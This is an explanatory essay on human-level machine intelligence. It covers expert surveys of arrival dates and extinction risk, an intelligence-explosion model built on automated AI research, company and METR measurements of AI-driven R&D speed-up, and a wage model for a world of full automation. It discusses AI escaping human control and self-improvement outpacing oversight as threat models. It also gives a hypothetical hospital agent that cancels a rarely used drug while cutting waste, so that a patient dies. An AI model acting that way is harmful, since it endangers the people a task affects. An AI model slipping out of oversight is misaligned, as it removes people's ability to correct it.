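# The consequences of human-level machine intelligence and who would be responsible for them

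## What human-level machine intelligence means and what researchers expect of it

Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a machine, or a set of machines, that can do virtually all the mental work people do. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for the same thing. A superintelligence would far outperform the best human experts in nearly every field. The founders of AI research set out in the 1950s to simulate every feature of human intelligence, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta now openly pursue general AI. If they succeed, research could speed up, the economy could need far less human labour, people could struggle to control the machines, and power could shift greatly among people and states. These possibilities raise the question of who would be responsible for the results.

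Surveys are the main record of what researchers expect from HLMI, but not all surveys define HLMI the same way.

### Three definitions

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) asked about a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. A machine that could do office work, science and negotiation would qualify even if it could not do physical tasks such as carrying a tray.

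Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 that used a different definition. They kept the abbreviation HLMI but used it for "high-level machine intelligence", because they thought "human-level" was elusive and off-putting. They defined this as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". In hindsight, they wished they had explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work.

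Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter definition of HLMI in their October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They defined it as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". They told respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself the qualification.

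| Survey | When | Responses (rate) | What the machine must do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | 35 (41%) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |

Researchers did not give the latest date for the most demanding definition. This may be partly because the 2023 respondents had just seen the rise of ChatGPT. People may also answer from a general idea of "AI as good as us" and pay little attention to the exact wording of the definition.

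Answers to a second question in the 2023 survey suggest that the details of a definition also affect forecasts in less logical ways. Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116. By definition the two events hardly differ, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey also found gaps of more than sixty years.

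The researchers do not know why the forecasts for HLMI and full automation are 69 years apart. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about full automation first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to think of a job likely to be automated last, which could have made them more cautious. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that people may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or that they may have dated adoption despite being told not to. Even specialists can confuse the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, links the 69-year gap to the phrase "most human professions", which comes from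 Müller and Bostrom's definition, not the one used for the 2047 forecast.

### The Oxford poll of 2011

The earliest and smallest of the three surveys took place on 16 January 2011, when Sandberg and Bostrom polled the participants at a conference on machine intelligence held by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Thirty-five people responded, or about 41%. Eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy; the rest came from other fields, including physics, literature and business. Most had already thought a good deal about the subject.

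Respondents first estimated when HLMI would arrive, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. For the 50% date, the middle half of the answers ranged from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people gave answers implying that HLMI would never arrive.

Respondents then assigned probabilities to the types of organisation that might develop human-level machine intelligence first. The options were industry, academia, the military or government, small independent groups or individuals, open-source projects, and "other". Industry, academia and the military received the highest probabilities, with no statistically significant difference among them, though industry has since taken a clear lead. One participant remarked that government and military AI draws on industry and academia, and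 Sandberg and Bostrom presumed that a state would quickly take over any breakthrough of strategic interest. Write-in answers included the finance industry and an accident in a project with narrower aims.

Participants then judged how good or bad the ultimate consequences would be, using five boxes that ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". The answers clustered at the two extremes because many individuals gave strong weight to both, not because participants split into a hopeful camp and a fearful one. One participant added that both might come true together, with great benefits bringing an extraordinary need for control.

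Of the 32 respondents who said how closely the first HLMI would resemble a human brain, 8 expected it to be very close to biology, 12 expected a brain-inspired design and 12 a wholly artificial one. Respondents also named milestones that would mean HLMI was within five years: rat-level intelligence, the emulation of a monkey's brain, passing the Turing test, an AI able to do AI research at a human level, and AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. Finally, they estimated the probability that IBM's Watson computer would win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median estimate was 64.5%, and Watson won.

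Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey an informal polling of an already self-selected group, and told readers to take it with "a large grain of salt". That caution seems right for the predicted dates, but the pattern in the answers about outcomes is better supported, because much larger surveys found it again.

### Two larger surveys

Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 people in four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI in December 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field. They received 170 responses. Asked when the chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 50%, respondents gave a median year of 2040. The mean was 2081, because a few people named very distant years and nobody could name a year in the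 past. Asked when the chance would reach 90%, 16.5% answered "never". The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance that they would within thirty.

On the long-run impact for humanity, respondents on average assigned a probability of 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to a neutral result, 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom summed the last two and reported a chance of about one in three of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Participants in the AGI conferences gave existential catastrophe 24%, compared with 8% from the most-cited authors and 6% from the Greek researchers. The AGI participants, the most pessimistic group, supplied 72 of the 170 responses and so strongly influenced the overall average.

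Grace and her co-workers at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed more broadly. They contacted everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people took part. Each respondent who dated a milestone gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%. So 2047 comes from the combined curve and is not a date that a typical respondent wrote down. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. The 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, gave 2060 by the same method.

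The outcome question followed the Oxford model and offered the same five answer options. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% probability to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the mean was 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcomes.

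The best-known figures from the survey are the shares of respondents who gave that case at least a 10% chance. On the five-box question, 38% did. Grace and colleagues also asked each participant one of three more direct questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and 41% to 51% answered at least 10%, depending on the question. The median answers to the direct questions were 5% or 10%, so these shares do not mean that half of AI researchers expect extinction, but they do make it hard to treat such worries as eccentric. In CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%, in line with what a large minority of the field had said three years before.

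Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The most common worry was the spread of false information, not extinction, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, 73% for dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses, 71% for worsening inequality, and 47% for near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless.

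### Who answers, and how the question reads

People who think HLMI is impossible or a confused idea have little reason to answer a questionnaire about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They then chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, but only three replied, too few to settle anything. An older result that Müller and Bostrom reprint gives a better idea of how much the answers depend on who is asked. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41% said it would never happen.

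Other groups lean the opposite way. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 volunteers around the start of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of more than 10%. Epoch AI likens the volunteers to junior AI professionals in the AI safety community. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard almost the same extinction question that had produced a median of 5% among AI researchers, and the audience's median fell in the 40% to 60% range. These people had chosen to attend a talk on existential risk, so they don't represent any wider group, and two years of AI progress between the surveys may also explain part of the difference.

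Grace's team took more care than most, paying participants and keeping hints about the subject out of the invitation. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI. That is reassuring, because people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher odds of extreme harm, and too many of them would have made the results more pessimistic. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace complains that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Still, 85% of the researchers the team contacted in 2023 did not answer, and even with these precautions we can't know for certain what they think.

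Question wording affects survey results as much as selection does. Half of the 2023 respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and half gave its probability by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Of those asked about extinction from any future AI advance, 47% gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% of those asked about extinction because humans fail to control AI. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it should not seem more likely, but the difference is small and may be noise. Grace and colleagues also cite a much larger effect found by other researchers, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two versions of a question. The lower estimates came after they saw sample odds for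 rare events.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The newest of the three surveys is three years old. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, which is now a few weeks away. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly polled a fixed panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026, it asked them about AGI, strictly defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

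Both dates are estimates of when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. A November 2025 comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of the panel, describes how the institute had earlier presented a similar result as a plain probability and then corrected its report. The average expert had expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched events, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

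Müller and Bostrom warned that people tend to predict human-level machine intelligence about 25 years away, whenever they are asked. Their own respondents gave even odds of its arrival within about 27 years. The equivalent figure was 24 years in both the 2023 survey and the 2026 panel, though it was 38 years in the 2022 survey. Despite that exception, the similarity is a reason to read "2050" as meaning "within a working lifetime".

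There is also evidence that experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. He is a member of the panel and scored his own predictions too. Superforecasters underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a further AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. By Todd's account, AI seems to have done so in September 2026. One benchmark measures the longest software task an AI system can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. The 2026 panel's experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and a model reached 3.1 hours before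 the poll had closed.

Some forecasters have moved their dates accordingly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes a milestone at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Todd notes, however, that large effects on employment and GDP have not appeared, which is what most forecasters expected. Benchmarks also test a narrower range of abilities than "virtually all cognitive tasks". The panel's date of 2050 still looks more likely to be too late than too early, but a record of underestimating test scores doesn't show how much too late.

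Attitudes may also have shifted. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two questions differ too much for a clean comparison.

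### Four senses of "responsible"

The Oxford question about who would build HLMI was about cause, so someone who answered "industry" was not saying what industry owed to anyone else. In ordinary speech, "responsible" can refer to causing something or to owing something to others, and it has at least two other meanings. People arguing about AI often shift from one meaning to another.

Suppose a company trains an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps, and a hospital uses it to manage supplies. A manager tells the agent to cut waste, so it cancels orders for a drug that doctors seldom need, and a patient dies because the hospital has none. The agent, the people who trained it and the manager are all responsible for the death in the sense that they caused it. Responsibility in this sense doesn't require fault, so even a storm can be responsible for a flood.

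A duty to prevent harm, by contrast, exists before anything has gone wrong. The company may have had a duty to test the agent, the hospital a duty to check its orders, and a regulator a duty to keep unsafe products out of hospitals. Any of them could neglect that duty for years without a patient being harmed.

A person usually deserves blame for a past harm only if they knew, or should have known, what might happen and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, several people may have caused the death without any of them deserving blame.

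A court can still order a company that took every reasonable precaution to pay compensation if the law imposes strict liability, which is a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless. An insurer may then pay the compensation even though it didn't cause the harm or do anything wrong.

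## How machines that do AI research could speed up AI progress

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that one sufficiently capable machine would lead to others far more capable. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that the argument depends on each system building a successor that is better at building the one after it.

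Good's conclusion doesn't follow from repeated improvement alone. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor manages a further 5%, the next one 2.5%, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its predecessor, but none is ever much more than 20% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some necessary input runs short. So the modern debate is largely about whether each round of improvement makes the next one come faster or slower.

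### A workforce that builds its own successors

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the argument. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It warns that this could happen faster than society can adapt, and could weaken human oversight and checks on power.

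This version of the argument requires only AI systems that can do AI research, not a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. As these systems get better and faster, they amount to a larger research workforce, which builds better systems and so enlarges the workforce again.

Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, code, training data and methods that go into an AI system. A company can use an improved system for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years because they need new factories and production lines. AI could also speed up chip design, but each round of software improvement would take less time.

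The automated workforce could be very large from the start. OpenAI alone has enough computing capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ now. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing capacity to run than today's systems.

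With a large workforce of machines, AI progress could jump sharply once and then slow down. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on how fast research gets harder.

### When progress accelerates

Chan and colleagues use a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is lower, some of their effort is wasted, for example because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed workforce, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β.

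Once AI does all the research, the workforce is no longer fixed. Suppose a software improvement halves the compute needed to run an automated researcher. The same computers can then run twice as many, so E grows in proportion to A. If the improvement instead makes each system more capable, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still grows in proportion, and they concede that this is questionable. Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting it into the formula gives

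dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β (the "returns to research effort") is greater than 1. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is less than 1, it falls.

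For a worked example, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so an r of about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total is

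4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Small changes in the exponents greatly change the result, as two other cases show.

| λ | β | r | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 0.5 months | about 17 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | about 40 months |
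| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.5 months | 13.6 months | about 75 months |

In the last case, AI still does all the research and software still becomes 512 times better, but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. Fully automating AI research is therefore not enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

### How well anyone knows r

The worked example uses estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), which used historical data on AI progress. Chan and colleagues report central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for the three subfields. The 90% intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with progress that fades.

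The average λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster, whereas Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall just below 1 and the acceleration would vanish. That may understate r, since estimates of λ and β depend on each other and a lower λ would probably come with a lower β. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, β is 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The 17-month figure is best read as an example of how the formula behaves, not as a forecast.

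The estimates of r have problems too. Compute grew rapidly alongside research labour over the period Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress they credited to better ideas may have depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower once compute stopped growing so fast. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, and counting too narrowly or too broadly could bias r in either direction. Finally, economists have mostly checked such formulas against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than growth would be in an intelligence explosion.

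Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there forever, because AI software will eventually approach physical and computational limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Compute and data

The formula accounts for diminishing returns through β, but the worked example leaves out everything else that research needs, of which compute may be the most important. AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, and twenty million automated researchers would have to share the same machines to do this. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

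How much limited compute would slow AI research depends on how large the experiments need to be. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used changes in the relative prices of compute and research labour to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. The obstacle is much weaker if researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, as they already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's estimates inconclusive, so it seems fair to treat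 the question as open.

Compute could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Many past improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. In that case, automated researchers could invent much better algorithms that add no capability until someone builds more data centres. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because their computers kept getting larger. With a fixed supply of compute, they might look for algorithms that work well at that scale.

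Data raises a similar problem. According to work that Chan and colleagues cite, internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that know more than they do. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly avoided this problem by letting models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change code, run it and measure the result, but it suits biology less well, because the answer may depend on a slow laboratory experiment. Progress could therefore accelerate in AI research, programming and mathematics while staying much slower elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in every field.

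### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI systems do 90% of the work of a research project instantly and people do the other 10% at their usual speed. The project takes a tenth of the usual time, but improving the automated part can't shorten it further. The project will speed up further only if AI takes over some of the remaining tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this problem by separating efficiency, which is how much research an AI system does with a given amount of compute, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The usual formula adds up all research labour into one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading researcher such as Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. In his model, neither efficiency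 nor capability can make up for a lack of the other, because without enough capability the tasks left to people slow down the research, and without enough efficiency a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks.

Capability and efficiency each have their own r, and whether progress accelerates depends on the smaller of the two. Tadepalli estimates from recent data that r is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, which used values drawn from these ranges. It occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out compute for training and experiments, so the 49% isn't a complete forecast. Its more useful result is that the outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress, and published estimates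 of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study software and hardware together. Better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips let companies run more automated researchers. Chan and colleagues report that, according to this paper, explosive growth is possible in principle even if people still do some of the tasks, provided that automation advances fast enough in both fields. Cunningham and colleagues draw a second loop from the same paper, in which more capable AI earns more money to buy compute and data. These loops could relieve the shortages that would stop software progress on its own, but they would probably be slower. Nobody yet has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

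### The time each generation takes

The formula treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems arrive one after another, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. In the worked example, each doubling of software quality from the third onwards takes less than three months. Taken literally, the example also implies infinitely many doublings in about 19 months, which is impossible.

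Ord argues that these difficulties come from the choice of equation. He replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps and considers the "generation time", which is how long the feedback loop takes to go round once. If that time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then, however large the steps are. It could do so only if the generation time shrank towards zero, and did so quickly. Ord thinks this highly unlikely, because some part of designing and training a new system will always take time.

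This makes the most extreme outcome less likely, but it offers little reassurance about the others. Suppose a system's capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current value. Over five generations, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3.2 million, which takes fifteen months if each generation takes three. The example is invented, but it shows how growth could be explosive in the ordinary sense without ever reaching infinity.

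Training time still matters for more modest forecasts. Five three-month generations fit into 17 months, so each would have to deliver nearly two doublings to match the worked example. Companies may be able to avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its first training, or by finding faster ways to train a model of a given ability. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

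Ord also objects to what the models measure. When A stands for software efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour but leaves out any growth in intelligence. He regards the result as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But it would be a lower bound only if the efficiency model were right about everything else, including compute.

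### How near the threshold is

AI can speed up research for years without progress becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for the threshold at which AI systems could keep accelerating progress with no growth in human labour or compute. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. By their rough estimates, a 15% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which raises the score by one point. Progress therefore sustains itself if each new point makes research at least 15% more productive. If the gain is smaller, the next point takes longer to reach.

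The comparison with experience is encouraging for anyone who fears an explosion. The index rose by 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive. Even if the first model had given them no help at all, their productivity would have risen by only about 9% with each point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, in which case the true gain would be even smaller.

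But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the same fourfold increase had come within nine or ten points instead of sixteen, it would have met the threshold. However, the calculation counts each hour saved on coding fully as extra research, which understates the distance to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was not yet sustaining itself but might soon do so.

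### What the companies have measured

Companies have the best evidence on how much of their research AI already does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. Automation came first in engineering. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

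These numbers measure who does the work, and machines could take over more of it without speeding up progress. Even if staff become more productive, progress may not speed up by the same amount, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers working about five times faster would be enough. How close a reported productivity gain is to doubling progress therefore depends on which estimate is used.

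METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure progress at Anthropic more directly. Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

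METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Some caution about the cause is warranted, because a new method can speed up progress without AI having done the research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index scores had nearly doubled earlier, in April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

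Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that one leading indicator in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

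OpenAI also said in a July 2026 statement that its coding agents' share of research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months (cited in Cunningham et al.). This growth shows how much OpenAI expects to gain from the agents but does not measure its gains so far. In September the company acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026).

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion from METR's about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026, reported no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. Yet according to a Google statement that Chan and colleagues quote, its staff used AI in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas, to degrees that varied by task.

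In an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. Some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any AI help with building the next AI system, and such help could be large without speeding up progress if the research is also getting harder. The company's work may also have changed between October and late November. Outsiders can't easily find out, because public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes.

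## Output, wages and ownership once machines can do all work

Most people live on wages, so machines that could do every job would threaten their incomes even if the economy grew quickly. How much they could lose depends on what employers would still pay for human work. Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who joined an advisory council at Anthropic in May 2025, studies this in *We Won't be Missed* using a mathematical model of an economy in which machines can do everything. He concludes that wages would stay above zero, but that the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers instead of owners of capital, would shrink towards zero.

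### Which work machines would take over

The model treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. A person with the right skill does one unit of a given kind per hour, and a machine can do the same unit with α (alpha) units of compute. The total amount of that work, X, is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour that goes into it and Q is the compute. If no machine can do the work at all, α is infinite.

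Restrepo assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit and that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines AGI. This includes physical work, because computers can control machinery. A finite α means only that a machine could do the work with enough compute, and employers may have better uses for that compute.

Whether work would be automated depends on whether growth requires it. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people or advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while the economy grows, without its price rising uncontrollably. As examples of supplementary work, Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps his own profession, academic economics.

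Suppose people alone produced energy while computers did everything else. As compute grew, the rest of the economy could expand but the energy supply could not, so energy would become more expensive until using compute to produce it became profitable. The same would happen with any other bottleneck work, meaning work that growth depends on, if it were left to people. Machines would eventually do at least part of all such work, though people might still work alongside them. Supplementary work, which the economy can grow without, creates no such pressure, and people may always do some of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, presents this as a prediction about most jobs, but Restrepo raises it only as a possibility, since nobody knows which work future economies will be able to do without.

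### Why wages survive but stop keeping up

In the simplest case all work is a bottleneck, so machines do some of every kind. Multiplying the equation above by α gives αX = Q + αL. An hour of human work counts as α units of compute because it saves that much compute. Adding up all the kinds of work gives a single pool of resources, Q + H, where Q is now all the compute in the economy and H is all human work measured in compute.

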